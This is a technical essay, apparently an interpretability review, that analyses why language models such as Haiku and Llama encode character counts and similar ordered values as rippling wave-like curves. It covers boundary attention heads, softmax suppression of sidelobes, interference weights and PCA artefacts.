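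That plane contains the circle of fifths, in which neighbouring chords are seven semitones apart. Along the twelve-semitone scale, this circle is a wave with five cycles, close to the maximum of six. Chords a fifth apart often occur together in Bach's music, so a fast wave has the largest eigenvalue. Truncating the code would keep this wave and drop slower ones. So symmetry alone explains why the modes are waves, but not why slow waves come first.

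The third test used 188 stars and constellations in Mistral Large 2, a language model with 123 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had found that the model places them on a sphere. If similarity depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the modes should be spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere. Storan and colleagues found the slowest harmonics first, then faster ones, in this model and four of the six others.

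The link to text is weaker for positions in the sky. In the Wikipedia sample, co-occurrence had almost no relation to sky position. Storan and colleagues then searched 24 astronomy books and used the four in which the two were related. Vectors from those books matched the true positions with an average cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects, but choosing the books for this relation made a match more likely. The researchers suggest that the language model shows a clearer sphere because it was trained on more text of this kind, but they could not check its training data.

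### Character counts are not words

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues mention Haiku's counting curve as one of the structures that motivated their work, but their theory does not apply to it directly. Unlike the number "42", the state of being 42 characters into a line does not appear in text as a word, so it has no frequency *P*ᵢ, no co-occurrence statistics and no row in *M*.

Haiku also has no stored vector for each count. Gurnee and colleagues found that attention heads build the curve from token lengths. In the first layer, the output of each important head lies almost along a straight ray, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added. Heads in the next layer produce curved outputs and make the count more precise. An explanation based on text statistics would have to show why training leads these heads to build a rippled curve.

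The symmetry half of the theory carries over more easily than the statistical half. If the difference between 42 and 43 characters matters about as much as that between 82 and 83, a good code should treat both pairs alike. That symmetry produces waves whatever the source of the similarity. The statistical half still lacks a way to obtain the kernel from text.

*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) may help connect the statistics of text to the curves. It analyses a simplified model of next-token prediction that learns a vector for each context as well as for each word, and in which concepts emerge as principal components of the training data's statistics. A character count is a property of a context, so it could in principle be such a component. But the next token depends much more on how many characters remain in the line than on how many came before. In text with many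 line widths, what follows one context at count 42 has little in common with what follows another. This approach would therefore more naturally explain Haiku's separate code for the characters remaining than its code for the count.

We could also treat the count as a position along a path. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues suggest that a network trained to predict an animal's next location from its past movements would learn wave-like codes, because nearby places follow one another. Character counts also follow one another, increasing by the length of each token. But a language model predicts the next token, not the next count, so we can't derive the missing kernel from this comparison.

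Even with a suitable kernel, a full-rank exponential would not fit Haiku. It lacks the second positive stripe and spreads the variance over too many components. If the similarity declines at the same rate along the whole range, the first six components hold at most 91 per cent of the variance, however slow the decline. In Haiku, they hold 95 per cent. The widening of Haiku's band could explain the difference in variance, but not the stripe.

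Researchers could use small transformers trained on synthetic text, like Chaudhari's, to test directly whether the statistics of successive counts shape the code. They would vary the word lengths while keeping the line widths and network size fixed. If the statistics do shape the code, the similarity band should widen as the words get longer.

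## How well does the circle argument fit counts that have ends and widening bands?

The low-rank argument is exact for values on a circle with a similarity band of constant width. Character counts in Haiku meet neither condition, because a line of text has a first and a last character and the band widens as the count grows. Gurnee and colleagues derived ringing on a circle, and in their particle simulation they joined the last value to the first to avoid end effects.

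### What the ends do

Suppose that a code for 150 counts keeps the five slowest cosine modes of a line with mirrored ends and gives them equal weight. Let the angle α run from 0° at the start of the line to 180° at the end, so that each character adds 1.2°. Up to an overall scale, the similarity of the values at angles α and β is

*g*(α, β) = 1 + 2 cos α cos β + 2 cos 2α cos 2β + 2 cos 3α cos 3β + 2 cos 4α cos 4β

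The table gives the four waves at three places and the squared length of each vector, which is *g*(α, α).

| | cos α | cos 2α | cos 3α | cos 4α | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the line (0°) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Count 50 (60°) | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| Count 100 (120°) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 4.5 |

The start of the line and count 100 are both 50 characters from count 50. On a circle, they would be equally similar to it. Here, count 50 has an inner product of −2 with the start and −0.5 with count 100, so the trough towards the start, which is the nearer end, is four times as deep. Dividing by the vectors' lengths gives cosines of −0.31 and −0.11. Centring removes the constant mode and reduces the contrast, to −0.57 and −0.43.

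The difference follows from the identity 2 cos *a* cos *b* = cos(*a* − *b*) + cos(*a* + *b*), which splits *g* into two Dirichlet kernels of half height. One depends on the distance between the two values, and the other on the distance from one value to the other's mirror image beyond the end. The start of the line is its own mirror image, so both kernels contribute −1. For counts 50 and 100, the direct distance of 60° again contributes −1, but the mirror image is 180° away and contributes +0.5.

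The mirror images also make the vectors unequal in length. The vector at the start has length 3, compared with about 1.9 at count 25 and 2.2 in the middle. If missing neighbours act like zeros instead, the modes are sines and the end vectors become too short. With five sine modes of equal weight, the vector for count 1 is only 9 per cent as long as those near the middle. Plotting the lengths of Haiku's mean vectors against the count would help show which case is closer, which the published cosines cannot do because they leave out length.

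The ends also fix where the crests of a wave lie, whereas on a circle they could lie anywhere. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line similarly anchors the sparse features, which would explain why dictionaries of different sizes divide the counts into nearly the same ranges.

### A coordinate that removes the widening

Let the half-width of the band at count *c* be *a* + *bc*, and define a new coordinate

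*u* = ln(1 + *bc*/*a*) / *b*

The derivative of *u* with respect to *c* is 1/(*a* + *bc*). A short step in the count therefore changes *u* by the size of the step divided by the local width, so the band has the same width everywhere when measured in *u*. If *bc* is much larger than *a*, then *u* is close to a constant plus a logarithm of the count, and similarity depends on the ratio of two counts rather than their difference.

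For example, if *a* = 5 and *b* = 0.1, the half-width grows from 5 characters at the start to 20 at count 150. These values are not measurements of Haiku.

| Share of the range in *u* | *u* | Count | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1/4 | 3.5 | 21 | 7.1 |
| 1/2 | 6.9 | 50 | 10 |
| 3/4 | 10.4 | 91 | 14.1 |
| 1 | 13.9 | 150 | 20 |

If the modes are cosine waves in *u*, their periods, measured in characters, grow in proportion to *a* + *bc*. The slowest wave then crosses zero at count 50 instead of 75, and the next wave crosses at 21 and 91 instead of 37.5 and 112.5.

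The sidelobes stretch too. If a trough lies a third of the total range of *u* from the peak, then for count 50 the upper trough is 59 characters away and the lower one is 37 away. Widening therefore makes the sidelobes lopsided by moving the upper trough further out. A mirrored end also makes them lopsided, but it does so by changing the depth of the trough beside it.

### Equal steps in the count are unequal steps in *u*

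The waves in *u* are not exact eigenvectors of the similarity matrix, even away from the ends, because the counts are unevenly spaced in *u*. In the example, there are about five counts per unit of *u* at the start and about 20 at the end. Multiplying a slow wave by the matrix adds up the entries within the band, so it scales the wave by about five near the start and about 20 near the end, whereas an eigenvector must be scaled by the same factor everywhere.

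This much widening makes the discrepancy serious. A mode with eigenvalue λ cannot have a crest that exceeds all its neighbours within the band at a count whose row of similarities sums to less than λ. For a triangular band with the widths above, the sixth-largest eigenvalue is roughly 8 to 9. The modes with the six largest eigenvalues must therefore all fade towards the start of the line, with the fading starting at about count 35 or later. A six-dimensional code chosen to minimise plain squared error would represent the lowest counts worst, yet Haiku's count features are narrowest there.

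Giving common counts more weight could repair the argument. Low counts are more common than high ones because a line has to pass through them to reach the high ones. If training penalises errors in proportion to how often each count occurs, and that frequency falls as 1/(*a* + *bc*), every unit of *u* carries the same total weight. Waves in *u* then satisfy the equation for the modes again, except near the ends.

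The widening in Haiku could arise solely because some counts are more common than others. Even if the target band had constant width, a truncated code would resolve common counts more finely, so its central peak would be wider at rare ones. The widening therefore does not show that the target band itself widens.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* deals with a similar difficulty in two dimensions. The 48 contiguous US states are unevenly spaced, and the researchers could not solve for their modes by formula, so they computed them numerically, assuming that co-occurrence depends only on the distance between the states' centres. The leading modes were not exact waves, but they varied slowly across the map and agreed well with those of word vectors and a language model. This supports the expectation that slow patterns come first when values are unevenly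 spaced, but it does not test a period that lengthens as a count grows.

### Plain waves against principal components

Plain Fourier waves fall short of principal components by at most 10 per cent of the variance. Gurnee and colleagues consider this gap quite small, given that the waves do not account for dilation.

This comparison is a weak test for dilation, as the illustrative fourfold widening shows. A single plain cosine with half a cycle over the range captures 93 per cent of the variance of the slowest stretched wave. The two slowest plain cosines together capture 99 per cent of that wave's variance and 80 per cent of the next wave's. For a code made of these two stretched waves in equal amounts, plain waves would capture about 10 per cent less variance than principal components. The result for Haiku is therefore consistent with a band that widens several times over.

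The ends can also cause a shortfall. On a line with two ends, Fourier waves with whole cycles fit less well than waves whose number of cycles can increase by halves. For example, a sine with one full cycle captures only 72 per cent of the variance of a cosine with half a cycle. The size of the shortfall therefore depends on which frequencies the researchers allow. Fitting plain and stretched half-cycle waves to the same mean vectors would separate the two causes, especially if the researchers set *a* and *b* in advance from the widths of the sparse features.

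The results for the open models are also compatible with stretching. T-Tech's straight-line fits to the angles of the mean vectors have an R² of 0.983 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.977 for Qwen3-8B and 0.930 for Gemma-2-9B. These values don't establish a constant period, because even if the angle followed *u* exactly, a straight line would give an R² of 0.981 for a threefold widening and 0.970 for a fourfold one. Fitting *u* as well as *c*, and checking whether the errors follow a curve, would be a better test.

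Todd and colleagues' ideal helix, which has a constant period of 155 characters, captures 69 per cent of the variance of Llama's activations for counts from 20 to 150. When they extended the range to 300, it captured only 18 per cent, because the model's curve does not make a second turn in the three dimensions they examined.

Stretching could contribute to the missing turn. With the illustrative widths, a wave that completes its first turn at count 155 would complete its second at about 790 instead of 310. But Todd and colleagues chose the three directions using text wrapped at 150 characters, and the model may represent longer counts along other directions, so the missing turn doesn't show that the period stretches.

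### Sharper peaks in later layers

Gurnee and colleagues trained probes after each of layers 0 to 3 and compared them at counts 30, 60, 90 and 120. They found that Haiku's peaks sharpen and its rings strengthen with depth. They link the change to greater curvature and say their model predicts the stronger ringing.

A narrower ideal band would sharpen the peaks and raise the rings by giving the faster waves more weight, but a more accurate count would do the same. If the model's estimate varies among tokens with the same true count, averaging their vectors blurs the code and weakens fast waves more than slow ones. Gurnee and colleagues separately found that five important attention heads in layer 0 predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and that eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97, which corresponds to a fall in the typical error from roughly ten characters to six.

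For the circular code with five equally weighted modes and normally distributed errors, reducing the standard deviation of the errors from ten characters to six deepens the trough in the averaged vectors from −0.09 to −0.19 and raises the rebound from 0.09 to 0.15. The underlying code and its ideal band do not change. The published curves come from probes rather than averages, but noise in the training activations probably blurs probes in a similar way.

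The eigenvalues could help distinguish the two explanations, which peaks and rings alone cannot do. If only the noise changed, the logarithm of each wave's gain from one layer to the next should grow with the square of its frequency, up to a common constant. A narrower triangular band would produce a different pattern.

### The missing quantitative test

Gurnee and colleagues do not use measured eigenvalues to predict the height or spacing of the sidelobes. Neither do the two groups that studied open models, Todd and colleagues and T-Tech.

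*Symmetry in language statistics* makes the closest comparison, for months and years. It predicts whole matrices of inner products and, for years, accounts for the ends. But its full-rank exponential code does not ring, so the comparison does not test sidelobes.

A test for Haiku should not use both the measured eigenvalues and the measured eigenvectors, because together they reproduce the measured similarity matrix exactly, whatever caused the ringing. Researchers could instead take only the six largest eigenvalues, assume that the modes are cosine waves in *c* or in *u*, and predict the whole similarity curve for each count. Comparing the predicted heights and positions of the sidelobes with the measured ones would then be a real test.

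The counts that Gurnee and colleagues plotted are well suited to separating the effect of the ends from that of widening. If the ends are the only departure from the circle and affect both sides equally, the curve for count 30 should be the mirror image of the curve for 121, and the curve for 60 the mirror image of that for 91. Widening should break this symmetry by moving the sidelobes farther out at higher counts. In the illustrative example, the half-width is 8 characters at count 30 and 17 at count 120, so sidelobes on the same side should lie about twice as far out at count 120, wherever the line is long enough to contain them. Plotting the heat map against *u* should then make the stripes parallel.

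## Does ringing disturb the model's own computation?

When a code rings, a read-out tuned to one count also responds to counts far from it. For example, in the rank-5 code for 150 values on a circle, a neuron whose input weights match the vector for count 30 responds with strength 1 at count 30, −0.25 near count 74 and 0.20 at count 105. A later layer that used this response directly would treat count 105 as weak evidence for count 30.

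Haiku breaks lines accurately despite the ringing, which Gurnee and colleagues attribute to attention exaggerating the differences between scores. The waves that cause the ringing are also useful because they let a single matrix move every count along the curve.

### Interference between features

Each of Haiku's ten count features adds its own direction to the residual stream, and later parts of the model read along other directions. If these directions are not perpendicular, reading one feature also picks up others. Gurnee and colleagues regard ringing as the geometric form of this interference.

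A virtual weight is the effective connection from one feature to another, found by multiplying the matrices between them. An interference weight is a virtual weight that exists only because the features share too few dimensions. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied these weights in the small ReLU network from *Toy Models of Superposition*. The network has to reproduce each input feature at its output, so ideally every virtual weight between different features would be zero.

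With 100 features in 20 dimensions, many of those weights were not zero. When the researchers trained a second network from a different random start, the copying weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder task, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights would not separate the two kinds. Olah and colleagues call the work very preliminary and have low confidence in all of it.

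Comparing two networks would not expose ringing the way it exposed interference between unordered features, where chance decided which pairs interfered. In a code for counts, the order of the values and the number of modes determine the sidelobes, so two separately trained models could have nearly the same ones. Agreement between models would therefore not show that a sidelobe is useful.

Olah and colleagues also give two definitions of interference, which can classify ringing differently. Under the first, interference is the difference between the observed weights and the ideal ones. Every sidelobe then counts as interference, but nobody can observe the ideal weights. The second is based on how much the network's loss changes when a weight is removed. A trough could then count as useful if a negative response to distant counts helps to rule them out.

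Another of their experiments suggests that troughs do little harm. They trained a network on two sets of 100 features that were never active together, and the weights between the sets included very large negative values. The ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs, so this interference is harmless to a feature that should be off. Distant counts are never active together either, since a token has only one count. Rebounds are positive, so a read-out needs a threshold to ignore them. The encoders of Haiku's sparse features have such a threshold, which may explain why the features respond only to local ranges even though their directions ring.

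Interference also occurs in a trained language model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) examines a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The largest direct virtual weight from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight changes the output, it makes the prediction worse. It rarely changes the output much, because other paths lower the score of "utions" enough to make that token implausible.

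The same holds more widely in that model. When the researchers removed the 70 per cent of virtual weights that affected the output least, the loss rose by only about 0.01 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 1 per cent. Some harmful weights had moderate effects, but the most influential weights were all helpful. These results don't concern counts, but they show that training can leave a large, useless connection in place when something later cancels most of its effect.

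### Heads that compare the count with the line width

In Haiku, the clearest place to look for damage from ringing is the comparison between the character count and the line width. The model represents the count at the current token and the width of earlier lines at the preceding newline tokens. It compares the two using attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads.

An attention head multiplies the current token's vector by a query matrix and each earlier token's vector by a key matrix. The inner product of the two results is the score for that earlier token. Softmax then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives shares of attention that add up to 1.

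Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 probes for line width to go with the 150 for character count, and compared the two sets before and after applying a head's matrices:

| Where the probes are compared | Best match | Highest cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | count equals width | about 0.25 |
| After a boundary head's matrices | count slightly below width | about 1 |
| After a random head's matrices, same layer | almost no structure | not given |

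The two curves initially lie in largely different directions. The boundary head brings them together and rotates one relative to the other, so that a count lines up with a slightly larger width. The score for the newline is therefore highest when the line is nearly full, whatever its width. These cosines compare probes rather than the vectors of individual tokens, which also contain noise and unrelated information.

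The output of a single boundary head is ambiguous. The first one that Gurnee and colleagues describe produces similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining, presumably because its response peaks somewhere in between. Haiku has several sets of boundary heads, usually about three to a set, with different offsets. The first head's output changes most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain, the second's when 10 to 20 remain, and the third's when 5 to 15 remain. Each head's outputs lie almost on a line, but their sum traces a two-dimensional curve on which the character counts are evenly spaced.

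The inner products between counts and widths also ring. Combining the heads probably does little to cancel this, because their offsets differ by only a few characters and the rebounds are likely much wider than that.

### How far softmax limits the damage

Gurnee and colleagues state that softmax makes the model robust to the ringing in these scores, but they report no separate test. For example, suppose one newline matches the current count with a similarity of 1, another sits on a rebound with a similarity of 0.2, and the head multiplies similarities by 10. The scores are 10 and 2, so the first newline gets *e*⁸, or about 3,000, times as much attention as the second. It gets about 270,000 times as much as a newline in a trough with a similarity of −0.25.

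Softmax also narrows the peak. In the rank-5 code, similarity falls to half its maximum after 18 steps, but the exponential of the similarity, with the same scaling, falls to half its maximum after about six.

The protection depends heavily on the scaling. If the head multiplies similarities by 5 instead of 10, the ratio falls from 3,000 to 55, and if it multiplies them by 2, the ratio is only 5. Even when the multiplier is 10, a thousand tokens with scores at the level of the rebound would together receive a quarter of the attention.

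A more serious limit is that the peak and the rebound have to compete at the same moment. This happens in a document that mixes two line widths, where the count may match one width and fall on the rebound of the other. In ordinary wrapped text, all the earlier lines have about the same width, so when the count is on the rebound for one newline, it is on the rebound for all of them. The rebound then competes only with the other tokens in the text.

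The next table shows the attention that one newline receives when there are 100 other tokens. The scores are illustrative, with similarities again multiplied by 10.

| Newline's similarity | Share if the other tokens score 0 | Share if the other tokens score 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, 1 | 99.5% | 80% |
| Rebound, 0.2 | 6.9% | 0.1% |
| Unrelated, 0 | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| Trough, −0.25 | 0.1% | less than 0.01% |

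If the other tokens score 0, the rebound draws seven times as much attention as an unrelated count would. With ten earlier newlines instead of one, it would draw 42 per cent of all attention, and the head could signal the end of a line far too early. If the other tokens score 4, the rebound has almost no effect, though the peak draws somewhat less attention. Softmax therefore protects the model when the other tokens' score lies between those of the rebound and the peak.

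Measuring the boundary heads' attention to newlines at every count would show whether Haiku has such a background. Gurnee and colleagues only studied cases with fewer than 40 characters remaining, and a rebound could occur further from the end of the line.

Softmax does not protect parts of the model that read the residual stream without it. Feed-forward neurons can block a single rebound with a threshold, but that threshold may fail when interference from several features adds up.

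An experiment on month arithmetic gives reason to doubt that small distortions in a code cause many errors. Todd and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "What month is four months after June?" by moving its number features closer to ideal circles. Accuracy rose from 36.3 to 73.3 per cent. But when they copied only the adjusted features into the original model, accuracy was 37.3 per cent. The distorted features were evidently not the main obstacle, although the original model's later layers may have been adapted to them. The experiment did not remove ringing. A direct test would have to remove the sidelobes without changing the central peak.

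### One matrix that moves every count

A boundary head has to match count 45 with width 50 and count 95 with width 100, using the same matrices for both. It therefore needs a linear map that moves every vector the same distance along the curve. A truncated Fourier code on a circle has such a map.

Gurnee and colleagues prove this by starting with the ideal code, before truncation. Let *X* be the ideal similarity matrix and let **v**ⱼ, the vector for value *j*, be column *j* of its square root. Let *P* be the matrix that moves every coordinate one place round the circle. Because *X* is circulant, it commutes with *P*, and so does its square root. Moving the coordinates of **v**ⱼ therefore gives the next column:

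*P***v**ⱼ = **v**ⱼ₊₁

Now let *K* be the projection that keeps the largest modes. Shifting a wave changes its phase but not its number of cycles, so *P* turns each sine-cosine pair into a mixture of the same two waves. If *K* keeps or drops whole pairs, it makes no difference whether the shift or the projection comes first:

*P*(*K***v**ⱼ) = *K*(*P***v**ⱼ) = *K***v**ⱼ₊₁

The map that moves the ideal vectors therefore also moves the truncated ones. In the five coordinates of the rank-5 code it is a small matrix. Let φ be the angle of a value on the circle and α the angle of one step, which is 2.4° for 150 values. Each row gives the recipe for one new coordinate:

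| New coordinate | constant | cos φ | sin φ | cos 2φ | sin 2φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **constant** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **cos(φ + α)** | 0 | cos α | −sin α | 0 | 0 |
| **sin(φ + α)** | 0 | sin α | cos α | 0 | 0 |
| **cos 2(φ + α)** | 0 | 0 | 0 | cos 2α | −sin 2α |
| **sin 2(φ + α)** | 0 | 0 | 0 | sin 2α | cos 2α |

Each 2-by-2 block is a rotation. A shift of five characters uses the same matrix with angles of 12° and 24°.

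Models can use the same construction for token positions. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a matrix that rotates each frequency plane by its own angle, turning every position vector into the one before it. Applying it *j* times moves back *j* positions. *AdaRoPE* (2026) explains that RoPE's built-in rotations make the position part of the score depend only on the distance between two tokens, because undoing one token's rotation and applying the other's leaves a single rotation by the difference.

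A pure rotation slides the similarity curve along, so the sidelobes keep their heights. A head can also taper the curve by shrinking the blocks for the faster waves as it rotates them. Multiplying the two blocks by 0.75 and 0.25, for example, would apply the Hann weights discussed earlier, which nearly remove the sidelobes but widen the peak. The scores in Haiku's boundary head still ring, so the head probably doesn't taper them strongly. If softmax already suppresses the rebounds, keeping the peak narrow may be more useful than reducing them further.

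On a line with mirrored ends, the shift is only approximate, because the map needs the sine and cosine at each frequency and the code contains only the cosines. The other cosines can approximate most of the missing sine terms. For 150 counts and five equally weighted modes, the best linear map shifts the vectors by five characters with an average squared error of about 1 per cent of their squared length. For a shift of ten characters, the error is about 4 per cent.

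A widening band creates a different problem: if the waves stretch as the count grows, the same rotation moves high counts further than low ones. With the fourfold widening in the earlier example, a rotation that moves 42 to 47 would move 140 to about 150. Gurnee and colleagues report an average offset for each head. Checking whether the offset grows with the count would show how closely the heads resemble pure rotations.

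The evidence for a shift map in open models is only indirect. T-Tech found that Llama-3.1-8B's curve turns by an average of 1.94° per character in the plane of the first two components, whereas the fitted period given earlier corresponds to 2.3°. A fitted line gives more weight to the middle of the range, so the curve probably turns faster there than near the ends. A single rotation of this plane would therefore fit only roughly. T-Tech did not examine the attention heads.

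The curves from the particle simulation generally have no shift map. In six dimensions, six independent vectors and their successors determine a linear map. With 100 particles, that map would also have to send the other 94 vectors to their successors, and for a generic curve it does not.

The need for shifts could lead a model to build its code from waves even without pressure to match an ideal band, as with the helix in GPT-2. But that need alone does not favour slow waves. A code made of waves with 7 and 11 cycles would shift just as exactly, although neighbouring counts would be much less similar.

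## Are the ripples in the model or in the analysis?

Principal component analysis (PCA) can produce waves from data in which nothing oscillates, as Max Shinn described in a 2023 PNAS paper, *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*. The helices in Haiku's character counts and GPT-2's token positions come from PCA plots, so they could be artefacts too. The cosines between Haiku's mean vectors are safer evidence because they are computed without PCA. But centring can deepen the troughs in those cosines, and training a probe can create ringing that the model's own vectors don't have.

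### Waves from smooth or shifted signals

Commenting on Shinn's paper in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) explain that wave-like components arise when signals are smooth in time or space, or when they are shifted copies of each other. The low-rank argument also starts from smoothness, meaning that neighbouring points have similar values. Shinn's code for the figures, *figures from pca paper* (2024), uses simulated 1/f noise, whose slow fluctuations are stronger than its fast ones, as well as brain scans and recordings from monkeys.

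PCA uses only the covariances of the data, so very different datasets can have the same components. Dyer and Kording give three examples with identical principal components: a single cloud of points, a mixture of several clouds and the outline of a dinosaur.

The effect of shifts follows from a short calculation in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*. Suppose that many neurons respond with the same bell-shaped signal *z*(*t*), but neuron *i* has strength *a*ᵢ and a small time shift τᵢ. Its response is then approximately

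*a*ᵢ*z*(*t* + τᵢ) ≈ *a*ᵢ*z*(*t*) + *a*ᵢτᵢ*z*′(*t*)

One component would describe the whole population if there were no shifts, but with them PCA finds a second component shaped like the slope of the bell, positive and then negative. Higher-order terms add components with more swings. In recordings from monkeys comparing vibrations, the second and third decision-related components closely resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one.

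Methods that look for rotation can also give misleading results. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* tests one of them, jPCA, on simulated neurons that each respond one millisecond after the previous one. jPCA returned noise when the timing was the same in every condition, but it produced circles when the responses started 150 milliseconds later in half of the conditions, even though their sequence was unchanged.

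The shifts are a nuisance in these recordings, but they are part of the code in Haiku because the response curves of its ten count features are roughly shifted copies of one hill. PCA should find wave-like components in such a code, so it would be a mistake to conclude from them that the model contains a separate oscillating signal.

### The random walk

A random walk gives an even stronger warning because its steps have no pattern. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied paths in which each position is the previous one plus a random step. In a space with many more dimensions than steps, the steps are almost perpendicular to one another, so if their average squared length is 1, the inner product of positions *s* and *t* is close to the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of *s* and *t*.

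After centring, the modes of this similarity matrix are cosines. For a long walk of *n* steps, component *k* places position *t* at a coordinate proportional to cos(π*kt*/*n*), and its eigenvalue is proportional to 1/*k*². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, the component's share of the variance is

6/(π²*k*²)

The first component therefore holds 61 per cent of the variance, the first three 83 per cent, and the first six 91 per cent. Plotting any two components against each other gives a Lissajous curve. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein tested this with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the plots closely matched the formula.

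The actual path turns by about 90 degrees at every step, but the plot shows a smooth loop because it leaves out the dimensions that contain most of the jaggedness. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* (hardmath123, 2020) describes how such pictures puzzled researchers in at least two fields. A 2016 paper on neural network training reported oscillations that were hard to explain, and a 1994 book on human genetics reported periodic patterns in genetic data.

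The resemblance doesn't prove that the data are random, either. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also examined the weights of an image classifier, ResNet-50, during training. The variances of the weights' components resembled those of a random walk with drift, even though the network was learning.

A high share of variance in a few components is thus weak evidence for a special code. Haiku's six components hold 95 per cent of the variance of the mean vectors, only slightly more than the 91 per cent for a random walk. In T-Tech's results for open models, three components hold 97 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and 79 per cent for GPT-2, compared with 83 per cent for a random walk.

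If the curve in a PCA plot bends, the full curve in the model bends too, because projection cannot bend a straight line. But the plot cannot show whether the full curve is as smooth as its projection, since the model may contain waves that the projection leaves out.

### What centring does to the cosines

Cosines between unprojected vectors avoid these problems. In a random walk, the cosine between position *s* and a later position *t* is about √(*s*/*t*), which falls steadily and never becomes negative. If the walk is also pulled back towards its starting point, in proportion to its distance from it, the similarity between positions eventually declines exponentially. The components are still waves, but the cosines don't ring, so the ringing in Haiku's mean vectors needs an explanation other than phantom oscillations.

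Centring is one candidate for the troughs. On a circle, it removes the constant mode. The rank-5 code with equal eigenvalues has a similarity of (1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ)/5, which becomes

(2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ)/4

Centring leaves the trough at the same angle but deepens it from −0.25 to −0.56. It also shrinks the rebound on the opposite side of the circle from 0.20 to 0. Ringing therefore looks stronger when measured by the depth of the trough, but weaker when measured by the height of the rebound.

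On a line, centring can also create a rebound without any truncation. Suppose that similarity falls exponentially, to 37 per cent after every 20 characters, over a range from 0 to 150. Treating the count as continuous, the average similarity of count *s* to the whole range is

*m*(*s*) = (20/150) × (2 − exp(−*s*/20) − exp(−(150 − *s*)/20))

This average is about 0.26 in the middle and 0.13 at either end, because a value at the end has neighbours on only one side. If *M* is the average over all pairs, which is 0.23 here, the centred inner product is

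exp(−|*s* − *t*|/20) − *m*(*s*) − *m*(*t*) + *M*

Far from *s*, the exponential is almost zero, but *m*(*t*) still shrinks as *t* approaches the end. Centring therefore subtracts less there, and the similarity rises again. For count 50, the cosines are:

| Count | Before centring | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 75 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.08 | −0.27 |
| 118 | 0.03 | −0.31 |
| 135 | 0.01 | −0.28 |
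| 150 | 0.01 | −0.18 |

The original code has no negative similarities and has lost no modes, but its centred cosines fall, turn negative and rise again, which counts as ringing under the definition used so far.

Two details distinguish the effect of centring from that of truncation. In this example, the rebound stays negative for every count, whereas Haiku's outer stripes are positive. The trough also moves too slowly. Before the similarities are divided by the vectors' lengths, the lowest is at about 120 for count 50 and at 145 for count 100, so the trough moves only half a character for each character of count. Away from the ends, the trough of a truncated band of constant width stays a fixed distance from the peak, so it moves a full character for each character of count. In a heat map, truncation produces stripes parallel to the diagonal, while centring produces a dark region that fades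 towards the far edges.

A random walk shows the same end effect. After centring, the cosine between its first position and later ones falls to −0.61 about three-quarters of the way along, then rises to −0.50 at the end.

### What averaging and probes add

Averaging over tokens is less likely to create troughs. If a model's estimate of the count varies between tokens, the mean vector for count 42 is a mixture of the code vectors for nearby counts. The inner product of two such mixtures is a weighted average of the original inner products, with no negative weights, so it can't be negative unless some of the original inner products are.

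However, averaging can also bring in other properties that vary with the count. A token that ends at the third character of a line can be at most three characters long, so the mean vectors for the lowest counts also carry information about short tokens. Haiku has a curved code for token length, which could distort the first few rows and columns of the similarity matrix. Sampling errors could also make neighbouring counts look alike, because their tokens often come from the same lines of text. Enough text would make these errors negligible, but it wouldn't remove the effect of token length.

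Probes change the similarities more. Adding the same vector to all 150 weight vectors of a jointly trained classifier does not change its predictions. Standard training from small starting weights, or with a penalty on large ones, therefore makes the weight vectors sum to nearly zero, so they are centred without a separate centring step.

Probe training also favours faster waves. The effect is easiest to calculate for a least-squares probe, which tries to output 1 for its own count and 0 for all others. Suppose the activations are mean vectors plus noise that is equally strong in every direction. If a wave has eigenvalue λ in the centred similarity matrix of the mean vectors, its eigenvalue in that of the probes is

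λ/(λ + ν)²

where ν is the number of counts times the variance of the noise in one direction. When λ is much larger than ν, this is approximately 1/λ, so the strongest waves get the least weight. A probe needs only a small weight to read a large signal.

In a hypothetical example, 150 values lie on a circle, with a bell-shaped similarity curve that has a standard deviation of 30 steps. Noise blurs each value by about five steps, similar to the typical error of Haiku's probes.

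| | Similarity at 39 steps | Similarity at 75 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors, uncentred | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Vectors, centred | −0.14 | −0.83 |
| Probe weights | −0.69 | 0.38 |

Neither set of vectors rings, because their similarity keeps falling until the opposite side of the circle. But the probes ring strongly, with a positive rebound, even though the code has lost no modes.

Gurnee and colleagues used logistic probes, so these figures are only a guide to what happened in Haiku. The mean vectors for character counts also ring, so the probes cannot be the only source of the pattern there. But for table rows and columns, the only evidence of ringing comes from probes, so those codes may not ring at all.

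### What the interventions in Haiku establish

An intervention can test whether the model uses a pattern that PCA finds. Gurnee and colleagues removed the leading principal components of the count vectors from a single early layer and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. The loss rose substantially only when the next token was a newline. As a control, they also removed the same number of random directions.

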